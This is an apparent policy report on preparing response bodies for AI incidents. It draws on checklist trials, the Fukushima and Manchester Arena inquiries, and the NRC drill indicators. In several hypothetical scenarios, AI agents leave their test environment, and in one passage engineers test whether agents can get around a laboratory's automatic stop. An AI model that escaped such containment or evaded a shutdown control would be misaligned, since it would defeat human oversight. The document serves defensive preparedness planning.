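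Jackson recommends investing in resilience, the ability to withstand an incident and recover from it. A hospital that can work on paper for a day is safer whether or not anyone understands what the agents are doing. He wants individuals, companies, and local and national governments to build resilience, and draws on the history of civil defence and of preparations for terrorism after 2001. Civil defence is an uncomfortable precedent, because Clarke's examples of fantasy plans include those for protecting the public in a nuclear war. A hospital's plan to work on paper could also be a fantasy, and the way to find out is to run a drill in which one ward tries it for a morning.

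### Expecting an emergency may normalise emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a different objection in October 2026. It accepts that AI could cause a real emergency and that a governor might in rare cases need emergency powers. But it worries that fear of catastrophe will lead state and federal officials to treat these powers as normal before any emergency has happened. In a poll it cites, 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. A governor who declared an AI emergency might therefore meet little resistance.

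Many American states wrote their emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. The laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and many let the governor suspend regulations, restrict people's movements and take over private property. Cato warns that these powers, if applied to AI, could let one official make sweeping and perhaps irreversible changes.

Some states hadn't settled the limits on their governors' emergency powers before the COVID-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato thinks these reforms were needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

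It therefore recommends that states set limits now. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a laboratory's internal warning that no outsider had examined. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the powers that apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

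This objection applies more to broad powers than to trained staff, since training gives staff no authority. But preparation could contribute to the problem. If every exercise ends with the governor declaring an emergency, officials may come to see a declaration as the ordinary next step. An office whose budget depends on the threat of AI emergencies also has a reason to find them. Cato does not show that exercises have had this effect, and its examples from the pandemic concern how long governors kept their powers, not how they had trained.

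The best reply is that Cato's limits depend on the kind of preparation that supporters of trained staff want. An independent body can supply findings in time only if it already employs people who have practised examining a laboratory's logs quickly. Otherwise, a governor warned by a laboratory at night must either wait, perhaps while agents are still spreading, or act without the evidence the law requires. Officials who have practised narrower measures, such as asking a cloud provider to suspend some accounts, may also be less tempted to declare an emergency.

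Cato answers the worry about speed by saying that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is clearly true of the 14-day limit, but less clear for the requirement of objective findings, which are hardest to get in those hours. One solution would be to let officials order brief, reversible steps on weaker evidence and require independent findings for anything that lasts longer or does more damage.

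### Where the next dollar or hour should go

If a laboratory has no automatic way to stop its agents, the argument from speed is a strong reason to spend its next dollar on building one. Its engineers should then spend a few hours testing whether agents can get around it. Once the control works, the next hour is better spent on a drill in which it fails, or one in which staff have to decide whether to restart the agents after a false alarm.

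A government body that has never held an exercise should probably start with a tabletop exercise, even if most of its powers and thresholds are missing, because it takes only a morning. A body that already has a list of unsolved problems can delay its next exercise. A lawyer could use the time to draft the clause that gives the body's officers access to a vendor's logs.

Clarke and Perrow give managers a reason to change the exercises they already pay for, and the change need not cost much. Managers could replace one familiar scenario with one the playbook does not cover, and report what went wrong to the people who control the budget. New money would go to backups and manual procedures at hospitals, power companies and other organisations that AI agents could damage.

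Cato's limits would mostly take up legislators' time. The response body would need a few hours of its lawyers' work, and perhaps an extra hour at the end of an exercise for officials to practise giving their powers back.

Much of this spending does not compete with training, since a state legislator would not otherwise be running drills, and a hospital's backup budget does not pay for a laboratory's exercises. The harder choice is how to use the few engineers who understand a laboratory's agents well. They have to build the automatic stop, make sure the systems keep useful logs, and take part in the exercises. If they cannot do everything at once, they should connect the stop first, because their missing an hour of a tabletop exercise does less harm than an hour in which nothing can halt the agents.

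## Why untrained staff may not use a plan that exists

After an automatic stop, people still have to decide whether to restart the agents, whom to warn and what evidence to keep. A response body that puts other preparations ahead of training will rely on its written plan for those decisions, and a plan helps only if somebody carries it out. In his 1989 book *Disaster Response*, the American physician Erik Auf der Heide used the term "paper plan syndrome" for the illusion that an organisation is prepared because it has written a plan. He thought a plan could fail because its writers misjudged how people behave in disasters, overlooked other organisations, or did not provide the resources it needed. It could also fail because nobody had trained the people meant to use it, or because those people did not accept it.

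Training cures only some of these faults, so it helps to know where a plan breaks down. An officer has to get through seven steps between a plan on file and a plan carried out:

1. She knows that the plan exists.
2. She recognises that the event in front of her falls under it.
3. She finds it and opens it.
4. She believes she has the authority to act on it.
5. She and her colleagues divide up the roles.
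6. They perform the tasks under stress.
7. They join up with other organisations, which have plans of their own.

Suppose she has a 90% chance of completing each of the seven steps, and that the steps are independent. Her chance of completing all seven is 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 48%. If her chance of opening the plan is only 30%, the total falls to 16%. Teaching her the other six steps perfectly would raise it only to 30%, while raising her chance of opening the plan to 90% would bring it back to 48%. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and officers sometimes do the right thing without a plan. But they are a reason to find the weakest step before paying for a course that covers all of them.

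### Knowing about an aid and opening it

Hospitals are a good place to study the early steps because many keep short printed guides to rare emergencies, called cognitive aids, and researchers can count who uses them. As early as 1924, the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed posting the steps for treating a cardiac arrest on the operating room wall and holding routine drills for the staff. The idea did not spread widely in medicine over the next 60 years, according to *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024).

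The US Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces, sent an aid for anaesthetic emergencies to its hospitals. Six months later, it surveyed the people who gave anaesthetics there, in a study published in 2007. Of those who replied, 87% knew about the aid, but only 7% had used it in an emergency. Half had used it only for reference, and 30% knew about it but had never used it.

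Many of these people may have had no suitable emergency in six months. But those who had used the aid in an emergency reported about as much exposure to emergencies as those who had not, so a lack of opportunity does not easily explain the difference. Emergency users were more likely to have first heard about the aid in a formal orientation (53% had), while non-users were more likely to have heard about it from a colleague. This fits the idea that a proper introduction gets people to use an aid. But hospitals that run good orientations may also have senior doctors who expect staff to use the aid, and the survey could not separate the effects of the two.

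Gawande's team found a similar gap with its own 12 crisis checklists. Six to nine months after two American hospital organisations put them in their operating rooms, 83% of the staff who answered a survey knew the checklists were there and 64% had looked through them. Only 17% had been involved in a case in which they used them. The response rate was 19%, and people who like checklists were probably more willing to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

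Few of these staff can have had much training. Judging by the 645 replies, about 3,400 people received the survey. The team had trained 362 clinicians, some of them at a third hospital abroad, so at most about one in nine of the people surveyed had taken its course. In the two-hour course, clinicians managed a simulated crisis without the checklists, discussed it, learned about the checklists, and then managed another crisis with them. Before the course, 64% said they would be comfortable reading the steps of a checklist, and afterwards 91% did. Gawande and colleagues did not report whether people who had taken the course used the checklists more often in real operations, which would have been better evidence than how comfortable they felt.

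Staff who know about an aid may still have to hunt for it. Malignant hyperthermia is a rare and dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics, and British hospitals have a national guideline for treating it. *Keeping it in the family* gives first-hand examples of hospitals that display the guideline as a poster, attach it to the anaesthetic machine or keep it in a folder. A doctor who changes hospitals therefore has to learn where it is, which takes seconds to teach and does not require a simulation. Knowing the location doesn't help much if the guide is out of reach. An AI response body would have this problem if it kept its only playbook on a network it had just disconnected.

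### What a good checklist can do by itself

A good checklist can help a great deal once a team has it in front of them. Gawande and colleagues tested their checklists in a randomised trial, published in 2013, with 17 operating room teams from three Boston-area hospitals. The teams, made up of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, worked in a realistic simulator with someone playing the surgeon. They managed 106 simulated crises in all, such as massive bleeding, cardiac arrest and a severe allergic reaction. Each team had the checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Doctors then scored the videos for 47 key steps, such as giving the right drug.

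The teams missed 6% of the steps when they had the checklists and 23% when they did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and tiredness during the day, the risk of missing a step with the checklists was 28% of the risk without them. Every team did better with the checklists. Because the researchers compared each team with itself, differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result.

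This is the strongest evidence in medicine for writing a good plan before paying for more practice, and it came from a fairly cheap tool. It is weaker evidence that a plan works for people who do not know the job, because these teams were working clinicians who already knew how to give an injection or restart a heart. The checklists were at the anaesthetic machine and the nurses' work area, so nobody had to remember they existed or search for them. Gawande and colleagues do not say how much instruction the teams had in using them.

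Even under these conditions, some participants started using a checklist but put it down mid-crisis. Others got better at using one as the day went on. Participants asked the researchers who should read the checklist, who could call for it, and whether to use it at the first sign of trouble or only after running out of ideas. The researchers concluded that putting checklists in operating rooms might not be enough to get staff to use them.

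A larger trial, *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, covered 80 teams and 240 simulated emergencies. Aids reduced the error rate by 9 percentage points in the main comparison, and by 17 points when the researchers counted only the teams that had followed the trial's instructions. The gap gives a rough idea of how much non-use matters, but teams that follow instructions may be better teams anyway, so non-use may not account for all of it. In 4% of cases the team used the wrong aid, which is a failure of the second step, recognising the event.

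Checklists have also failed to help. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a randomised trial in which primary care staff dealt with simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. The checklists made no significant difference to the care they gave. Many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a mask and bag, and staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly 76% of the time. A checklist can remind staff to give adrenaline, but they need to have handled an injector before to use it properly.

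Practice and a checklist can also provide some of the same benefits. In *Cognitive Aid for Anesthetic Preparation in An Emergency Situation*, trainee doctors prepared for an urgent anaesthetic, and then did so again after one simulation session, some with an aid and some without. Both groups became faster and completed more of the essential safety items. The group with the aid improved significantly on eight items and the other group on only two, but the two groups did not differ in the total number of essential items they completed. Repeating the same task exaggerates the benefit of practice, because doctors remember what they forgot the first time, but the group without the aid still improved considerably after one session.

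Checklists probably help most with tasks that staff can already do but might forget. The AI duty officer knows how to preserve evidence by asking an engineer to copy the logs, so "evidence preserved?" on a card may be all she needs. Explaining to a sleepy official why he should allow a shutdown is more like using the injector, because a reminder may not be enough.

### Giving someone the job of reading aloud

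In *Does every code need a "reader?"*, Burden, Carr and colleagues (2012) tested a simple way to get doctors to use an aid. They put trainee doctors through 31 simulated crises, each either a cardiac arrest in a pregnant woman or malignant hyperthermia. The trainees had gone over the aids in an earlier lecture, and the aids were on the resuscitation carts in the room. The rest of the emergency team worked for the researchers and included a medical student assigned to be the reader. If the trainee was failing to manage the crisis, the student first suggested using the aid and, if that did not work, read it aloud.

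Before the reader stepped in, no trainee completed every critical step in the cardiac arrest, and only 22% of the anaesthesia trainees and 31% of the obstetrics trainees had used the aid. In the other crisis, all the trainees diagnosed the problem correctly and gave the first dose of the right drug, after about seven minutes on average, but they then skipped other critical parts of the treatment. Only a third of them used the aid. After the reader stepped in, the teams completed all the critical actions in both crises.

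These doctors had learned in a lecture that the aid existed, but most of them left it on the cart. They had not all misread the situation, since the trainees facing malignant hyperthermia recognised it. One reason may be that stress impairs attention and memory, as *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* notes, so a person who most needs the aid is less likely to remember it. Another may be that a doctor treating a patient has no free hand or time to use it.

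The study was a small pilot and probably overstates the benefit of having a reader. It had no comparison group of trainees who continued without one, some of whom might have caught up with more time. The medical student who served as the reader also belonged to the research team, knew what was coming, and had permission to interrupt a doctor. A real junior colleague might stay silent. Even so, the difference was large. Only a third of trainees used the aid without a reader, but every critical action was completed with one, and a medical student could do the reader's job without much expertise.

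A response body could copy this by putting a second person on call to read the playbook aloud while the duty officer talks to the laboratory. The duty officer would then need less training in remembering the steps. The body would need to pay for the second person and tell him clearly that he may interrupt.

### Fukushima: a fallback that staff did not know they needed

In a simulated operation, researchers know which emergency they have set up, but real responders often have to identify the emergency with broken instruments. The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan shows that they can get this badly wrong.

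On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all the station's power. The Unit 1 reactor had an isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system that the other reactors lacked. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report* explains that the condenser takes high-pressure steam from the reactor core and condenses it into water, which lowers the pressure. When the power failed, fail-safe circuits fully or almost fully closed the condenser's valves, so it could no longer cool the reactor.

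The operators assumed that the condenser was still working, as did the staff of the emergency response centres at the station and at the Tokyo head office of its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). When part of the control panel started working again, the operators began to doubt that the condenser was working and eventually switched it off. This was not necessarily a mistake, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. But the operators did not properly report the decision to the station's response centre, whose staff went on believing that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

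With the condenser out of action, Unit 1 urgently needed water from another source. TEPCO's staff delayed pumping it in and releasing pressure from the containment vessel because they did not recognise that they needed to. The investigation committee thought the staff had missed an earlier chance to cool the core, but said it was too soon to judge whether acting earlier would have prevented the explosions.

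Lack of training explains much of this. The committee concluded that neither the operators nor the staff of the two centres understood the condenser well enough. Nuke Info Tokyo quotes the committee's finding that nobody at the plant had many years' experience of operating one, even counting training. An operator who had used a simulator to practise for a total loss of power might have known that the valves would close, and checked whether they had. Lost instruments also made the diagnosis harder, but the committee believed that the response centres still had many opportunities to notice the failure.

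Other failures at Fukushima had less to do with training. The government had planned to coordinate its response from a centre about five kilometres from the station, but the planners had not imagined a nuclear accident and an earthquake at the same time. After the earthquake, staff had trouble getting to the centre, and those who arrived lost communications and ran short of food, water and fuel. They finally had to leave, as better-trained staff would also have had to, partly because radiation was rising in a building that had no air filters. Another ministry had pointed out the problem with the building in 2009, and the nuclear regulator had not fixed it.

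Authority was unclear among senior officials and sometimes too loose among operators. The law let the head of the national emergency headquarters delegate powers to the head of the local one, but nobody issued the formal notice, so the local head had to order evacuations as though he had received it. At 2:42 a.m. on March 13, operators at Unit 3 worried that a cooling pump was delivering too little water and switched it off by hand, without asking anyone senior or making sure that they had a replacement. They then failed to lower the reactor's pressure enough to get water in by another route, and none went in until 9:25 a.m. An escalation threshold might have helped, such as a rule that nobody turns off the last working source of cooling without a senior manager's agreement.

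The organisations also failed to coordinate. Japan had a computer system that forecast how radioactive material would spread. It had lost the data on how much the station was releasing, but its operators still used it to predict the direction of the plume. According to the committee, neither the national headquarters nor the regulator thought of using these predictions, although they could have helped people choose a safer route out. The committee found no evidence that anyone from the ministry responsible for the system was in the room where ministers decided on the evacuation.

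In its interim recommendations, the inquiry therefore called for local governments to hold regular, realistic evacuation drills and for staff to learn what the radiation monitors were for. It also called for buildings and forecasting systems that would survive a major disaster.

### Manchester: a force that had exercised

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena in England, at the end of an Ariana Grande concert. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) heard from Andrea Bradbury, a retired counter-terrorism officer who had come to collect her daughter. The blast injured her legs, but she could tell at once that it was a bomb and did not think a gunman was involved. She rang the on-call counter-terrorism officer in neighbouring Lancashire three times to describe the scene, and later went to the headquarters of Greater Manchester Police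 to tell them in person.

Firefighters took two hours to reach the arena after the explosion, and only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. According to the journalist Ron Alalouff's summary, the inquiry concluded that better coordination and a less cautious approach might have saved one and possibly two of those who died.

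Inspector Sexton, the force duty officer, was initially in charge of the police response, which he directed by phone and radio. He applied Operation Plato, the national plan for a terrorist who is moving around with a weapon. The Independent explains that the plan requires commanders to divide the area into zones by level of danger, to protect responders from any attackers still there. Saunders found that armed commanders at every level substantially failed to do this in the first hour. Fear of a gunman who did not exist kept help away from the City Room.

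Overload was the most obvious cause. By 10:57 p.m., 26 minutes after the explosion, anyone phoning Sexton had difficulty getting through. "He simply had too much to do," Saunders concluded, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. More training might have made Sexton quicker at each task, but he still could not have answered several phones at once. Having another officer share the work would have addressed the overload more directly.

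Sexton, however, told the inquiry that he was not overwhelmed. He said he had deliberately withheld information from his counterparts in the other services because he feared they would stop sending key people into the City Room. Saunders did not accept that Sexton was coping. If Sexton's account is even partly true, he knew the plan well enough to predict how other people would act under it, and he disagreed with it. Auf der Heide's concern about plans that their users do not accept would then apply, and a drill in following the plan would not have addressed it.

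Inadequate planning was also to blame. The force's chief constable admitted that it had failed to plan properly, according to Police Professional's *Counter terror head ‘determined’ inquiry findings help shape response to terrorism*. Saunders wanted people who had worked as force duty officers to help review the force's plans, since they would know how much one person can do. Authority was less of a problem than at Fukushima because the plan clearly gave the duty officer initial command, but it also gave him too much to do.

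There is also good evidence that staff lacked training. *Manchester police warned in 2016 over terrorism strategy, arena inquiry hears* (2021) reports that police inspectors reviewed the force's readiness in 2016 and found that most of its duty officers felt ill-equipped for a terrorist attack and needed more training before they put Operation Plato into effect. The emergency services also had national principles for working together, known as JESIP, which required them to share information and assess risks jointly. Saunders thought JESIP had never entered their "muscle memory" and that each service fell back on its own habits.

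Repetition may not be enough to change those habits. The Conversation's *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services* suggests that staff who identify strongly with their own service may feel threatened by a new joint arrangement and put little effort into it. If so, an exercise held inside one service could make the problem worse by giving its members more practice in working without the others.

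These failures happened even though Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack. In May 2016, an exercise called Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack on a large shopping centre in the city, and the duty officer was overwhelmed then too. Saunders called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response (Jersey Evening Post, *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*). Six months before the bombing, the inspectors warned a senior officer that the force relied too heavily on its duty officer (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*). The inquiry found that the force knew about the danger by 2017 and did not do enough about it, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*.

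The 2016 exercise had therefore found a weakness, but nobody then took enough work away from the duty officer to correct it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that many of the failures on the night had already occurred in earlier exercises or real emergencies. Manchester is a good example of what happens when an organisation holds exercises but leaves its plan unchanged, not of what happens when staff have had no exercises.

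### The duty officer's night

The AI duty officer is more like Sexton than like a surgeon, because she is alone, on the phone, and depends on other people to tell her what is happening. She also has the Fukushima operators' problem, because the engineer who calls her at two in the morning does not know why the agents left their test environment. Each of the seven steps could fail in an ordinary way, and many of the remedies do not involve practice.

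| Step | How it could fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the playbook exists | She started last month, and a colleague mentioned it in passing | A formal briefing before her first night on duty |
| Recognising the event | She waits to learn why the agents left before calling it an incident | A trigger that depends only on what the agents are doing, and practice with confusing reports |
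| Finding the playbook | It is on an office network that she cannot reach from home | A printed copy beside the phone |
| Believing she may act | The plan allows her to wake the laboratory's head of security, but she feels she should ask her own manager first | A written instruction to call him without asking |
| Dividing the roles | She is talking, taking notes and looking up numbers at once | A second person on call who reads the steps aloud |
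| Performing the tasks | She forgets the logs until the engineer has begun rebuilding a machine | A short checklist and repeated drills |
| Joining up | The laboratory thinks she wants a written report by morning | An agreed opening message, and exercises with the laboratory |

A body could make several of these changes within a week and at little cost. Recognition, performance under stress and joint work would still depend on people, and the case for practice is also strongest in these areas. A more precise trigger makes recognition easier, but someone still has to judge whether a vague report meets it. An agreed message helps the first call start well, but the laboratory's staff may then ask a question nobody expected.

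A manager can find the weakest step by borrowing the method that Burden and colleagues used, adding help a little at a time. In a drill, the engineer calls at night, and the officer gets no help at first. If she does not open the playbook, someone hands it to her. If she still gets stuck, a colleague starts to read it aloud. An officer who does well as soon as she has the playbook needs a better place to keep it, or a habit of reaching for it. One who does well only when a colleague reads it to her may need a second person on the rota more than she needs another course.

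If an officer fails even with a reader, the manager should give the same scenario to his most experienced officer. If that officer succeeds, the first one probably needs more practice. If both fail, the fault more likely lies in the playbook, the workload or the powers that come with the job, and training every officer on the rota would not fix it.

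## How exercises are used to measure readiness

A manager who watches two officers work through the same drill can decide whether to retrain one of them or rewrite the playbook, but still cannot tell a minister how likely the response body is to cope with a real incident. Estimating that likelihood requires tasks that can be scored, a standard for each task, and enough attempts to rule out luck.

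### From a task to a score

Under FEMA's doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, planners choose the capabilities they want to assess and list the specific actions, called critical tasks, that each capability requires. They then set targets that combine a task, the amount of work staff have to handle, and the time allowed. FEMA's example of a target is to assess, contain and start cleaning up spills of hazardous material at a given number of sites within a given time.

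People designing exercises can easily forget to account for workload. A duty officer might get containment ordered within the required 30 minutes in every drill, but miss that target on a night when three laboratories call within the same hour. Greater Manchester Police's duty officer could probably have done any one of his jobs on its own.

The time limit should depend on how quickly the damage grows. If agents can reach a hospital's server in 20 minutes, a 30-minute limit is too long even if every officer meets it. FEMA expects organisations to base their targets on an assessment of threats and risks. Nobody can yet estimate the speed of an AI incident well, so a response body would have to start with a guess and revise it after each real incident.

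Planners then write injects that call for each task. For every inject, they record the time, the sender, the recipient, the message, the response they expect and the objective it tests. The duty officer's four tasks might look like this:

| Task | Standard | Inject | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | A provisional severity level within 10 minutes | The engineer calls but does not know why the agents left their test environment | The level she chose, and when |
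| Notify the right people | Everyone listed for that level within 20 minutes | One number on the list is out of date | Whom she reached, when, and what she told them |
| Reach someone who can order containment | A decision within 30 minutes | The laboratory's head of security does not answer | Whom she tried next, and when she got a decision |
| Preserve the evidence | The laboratory confirms that it has copied the logs before anyone rebuilds a machine | The engineer offers to wipe the machine | Whether she stopped him without a reminder |

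Consultants who run exercises for companies also like to add obstacles. Hurley, a reporter for the news site IT Brew, quotes one whose injects range from a chief information officer stuck in an elevator to a cyberattack during a storm. A more ordinary obstacle, such as an unanswered phone, is a fair test of whether the plan names a deputy.

After the exercise, evaluators combine their notes with logs and interviews to reconstruct what happened. FEMA separates this step from explaining why it happened. Evaluators then compare events with the plan and trace each failure to its root cause. Suppose the laboratory lost the logs because the engineer rebuilt a machine. The officer had not asked him to wait, because the playbook mentions evidence only on its fourth page. Moving that line to the first page would help every officer, not just the one who made the mistake, as retraining her would.

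Each correction needs an owner, a deadline and a retest. The retest should use a different scenario, because an officer who lost the logs in the first exercise will probably remember to save them if the same scenario is repeated.

### The four ratings

Evaluators using HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) give each target one of four ratings. "Performed without challenges" means that staff achieved the objective, followed the relevant plans and laws, added no safety risks and did not disrupt other work. "Performed with some challenges" means the same, except that the evaluators saw ways to improve. "Performed with major challenges" means that staff achieved the objective but disrupted other work, added safety risks or did not follow the relevant plans or laws. If staff did not achieve the objective, the rating is "unable to be performed". TRB's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026),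 for airports, has the same four ratings.

Three of the four ratings are therefore passes of some kind. The choice between the top two also depends partly on the evaluator, since a more careful one will usually find something to improve. The form has a space for a final rating of the whole capability but no rule for combining the ratings of individual targets, so an officer who notifies everyone quickly but loses the evidence could receive almost any overall rating.

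The scale is particularly misleading for discussions. CISA's *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise After Action Report/Improvement Plan Template* (2024) applies it to a tabletop exercise about a car bomb during a power cut. One objective is to "discuss" companies' emergency plans and how they would coordinate with government. A group can achieve that objective by having the discussion, and its report could then rate coordination as "performed without challenges" even though nobody had coordinated anything.

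The ratings still have some use, because evaluators have to explain each one in writing and planners may learn from the explanation what to fix. But a minister who sees only the rating also needs to know what kind of exercise it was, how long the task took, and whether anyone helped.

### The nuclear industry's indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has the strongest system in use for measuring readiness. It scores every attempt at a few important tasks as a success or a failure. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose those tasks.

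The drill performance indicator covers three tasks. Staff have to classify an emergency, notify outside authorities, and recommend measures to protect the public. Every occasion that calls for one of these is an "opportunity", and staff succeed only if they are both accurate and on time. The score covers the previous eight quarters:

Drill performance = (timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations ÷ all opportunities to make them) × 100

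The NRC assumed that a full-scale drill would provide eight opportunities: three classifications, three notifications, one recommendation and a notification of that recommendation. It expected a plant with one reactor to have about 60 opportunities a year from drills and shorter training sessions. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, plants must include declarations of real emergencies and evaluated exercises, and may add other simulated events that they formally assess. They cannot remove an opportunity because staff did badly, according to NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019).

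A plant that scores at least 90% is in the green band, and NRC leaves it to correct its own problems under routine inspection. Below 90%, a plant enters the white band and may get more oversight. Below 70%, it enters the yellow band, where NRC takes specific action. This indicator has no red band because NRC could not calculate what score would make a plant too dangerous to run.

NRC based the thresholds on past performance. Inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 covered about 1,410 opportunities, of which 51 were failures, a success rate of 96%. NRC assumed that staff had succeeded wherever inspectors reported no problem, so the true rate may have been lower. It then took the square root of the success rate, about 9.7, as the standard deviation, subtracted that from 96 and rounded the result up to 90. NRC admits that this was not rigorous. If opportunities were independent, a plant performing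 at the old average would expect four or five failures in 120 opportunities, and it would need 13 to fall out of the green band. A plant that performs much worse than average would therefore miss the threshold, but an average plant would rarely miss it through bad luck.

Combining the three tasks in one score can hide a serious weakness. On NRC's estimates, only about ten of a plant's 120 opportunities over two years would be recommendations to protect the public. A plant that got all ten wrong and everything else right would score 92% and stay green. NRC considered three separate indicators but decided against them because it thought there were too few opportunities and all three tasks depended on the same training, equipment and procedures. A more recent industry draft, NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), gives event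 classification and mitigation their own objective and metric. An AI response body should probably publish the combined score but also look at each task separately, since an officer who always forgets the evidence could still get three-quarters of her tasks right.

A plant could also get a good score by sending the same people to every drill, after coaching them through what NRC calls "dress rehearsals". A second indicator, for participation, makes this harder:

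Drill participation = (key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the previous eight quarters ÷ all key emergency staff) × 100

The thresholds are 80% and 60%. A drill counts towards someone's participation only if its results also count towards the performance score, so a plant cannot meet the thresholds with unscored drills. Some inspectors thought 80% was too generous, while the industry objected that the indicator measured activity and that no regulation required it. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, collects a similar figure in its *Emergency Response Organization (ERO) Drill Participation Index*.

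Before these indicators, a team of inspectors watched one exercise at each plant every two years. The new system gives NRC many more observations, but its validation was limited. NRC tested the performance indicator on data from 70 plants and found that the plants it flagged were generally those whose emergency preparedness already seemed to be declining. The indicator's results therefore matched inspectors' existing opinions, which were probably based partly on the same exercises. This does not show that a plant with a high score would handle a real accident better.

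### How many successes are enough

When an emergency calls for several tasks, the chance of completing all of them is lower than a 90% score on each would suggest. If the AI duty officer succeeds at each of her four tasks 90% of the time, and the tasks are independent, she will complete all four on about 66% of nights (0.9⁴). To complete all four on 90% of nights, she would need to succeed at each one about 97.4% of the time.

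Suppose the manager wants to show that the body completes all four tasks on at least 90% of nights. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the chance of 28 successful drills in a row is 0.9 to the power of 28, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 in a row is 4.7%. So after 29 straight successes, he can claim at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence, because a body below that level would succeed 29 times in a row less than one time in 20. If the body fails once, he needs 45 successes in 46 drills.

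Passing one exercise is weak evidence of readiness by this standard. A body that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single exercise, and one success supports only the claim that the success rate is above 5%. Passing a tabletop exercise is even weaker evidence.

This is a strict test, and it ignores whatever else the manager knows. Suppose he thinks the body is equally likely to be good, with a 95% success rate, or poor, with a 50% success rate. One success should raise the probability he assigns to its being good from 50% to 66%, and three successes to 87%. A failure in the first exercise should lower it to 9%. A few exercises can therefore help him decide where to spend money, especially if some go badly, but he shouldn't tell a minister that they demonstrate 90% reliability.

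Reaching 29 successes would take more than 14 years with two large exercises a year, but about seven months with a weekly 20-minute drill. Each drill has to include all four tasks in one sitting, because 29 successes at each task separately would show only that each is at least 90% reliable, and the response as a whole could still fail a third of the time.

The manager also has to decide whether he is measuring the reliability of the body as a whole or of each officer. If six officers share the 29 drills, each gets about five, and five successes without a failure support a claim of only about 55% reliability for any one officer. The body may be reliable on average while one officer is not, and an incident can happen when that officer is on duty.

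### Failures with a common cause

These calculations assume that one failure does not make another more likely. In practice, an officer whose phone stops working may be unable to notify anyone, reach anyone with authority or ask for the logs.

With four tasks that each succeed 90% of the time, the officer's chance of completing all four ranges from 60%, if no two failures ever happen on the same night, to 90%, if the failures always happen together. If the tasks are independent, the chance is 66%. Failures with a common cause raise that chance, but they also make it much more likely that all four tasks fail on the same night. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if the tasks are independent and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. A government that cares most about the worst incidents should worry more about that 1 in 10 chance than about the average score.

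Backups also help less when they can fail from the same cause. Suppose the officer has two ways to reach the head of security, each of which works 90% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If both rely on a network that is down 5% of the time, that figure falls to about 95%, even though each route still works 90% of the time. Planners who test the two routes on separate days may never notice this shared dependence unless they switch off the network in a drill.

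Repeated drills can be related in the same way. Thirty drills in six afternoons, with the same officer doing five in a row, are not thirty independent tests, because she may be alert that day or the five scenarios may resemble each other. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number in each group and r measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With five drills an afternoon and an r of 0.5, the thirty drills count as roughly ten independent ones. If all of them succeed, they support a claim of about 74% reliability, rather than the 90% that thirty independent successes would support. Spreading drills across officers, nights and scenarios takes little extra effort and makes each one more informative.

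NRC's indicator has this problem too. If a plant has eight failures in one drill and no others over the period, it scores 80% with 40 opportunities but 93% with 120. NRC noticed that this rewards plants for holding more drills and approved, because it wanted staff to practise. That is reasonable for a regulator trying to improve performance, but it makes the score less useful as a warning that a whole shift can fail at once.

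### Response reliability

Planners cannot run a drill for every way a response could fail. Engineers assessing a machine have the same problem, so they work out how its parts might fail instead of waiting for it to break. In the RAND paper *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, Jackson (2008) proposed assessing emergency response the same way. His measure, "response reliability", is how certain we can be that a response system will perform when needed.

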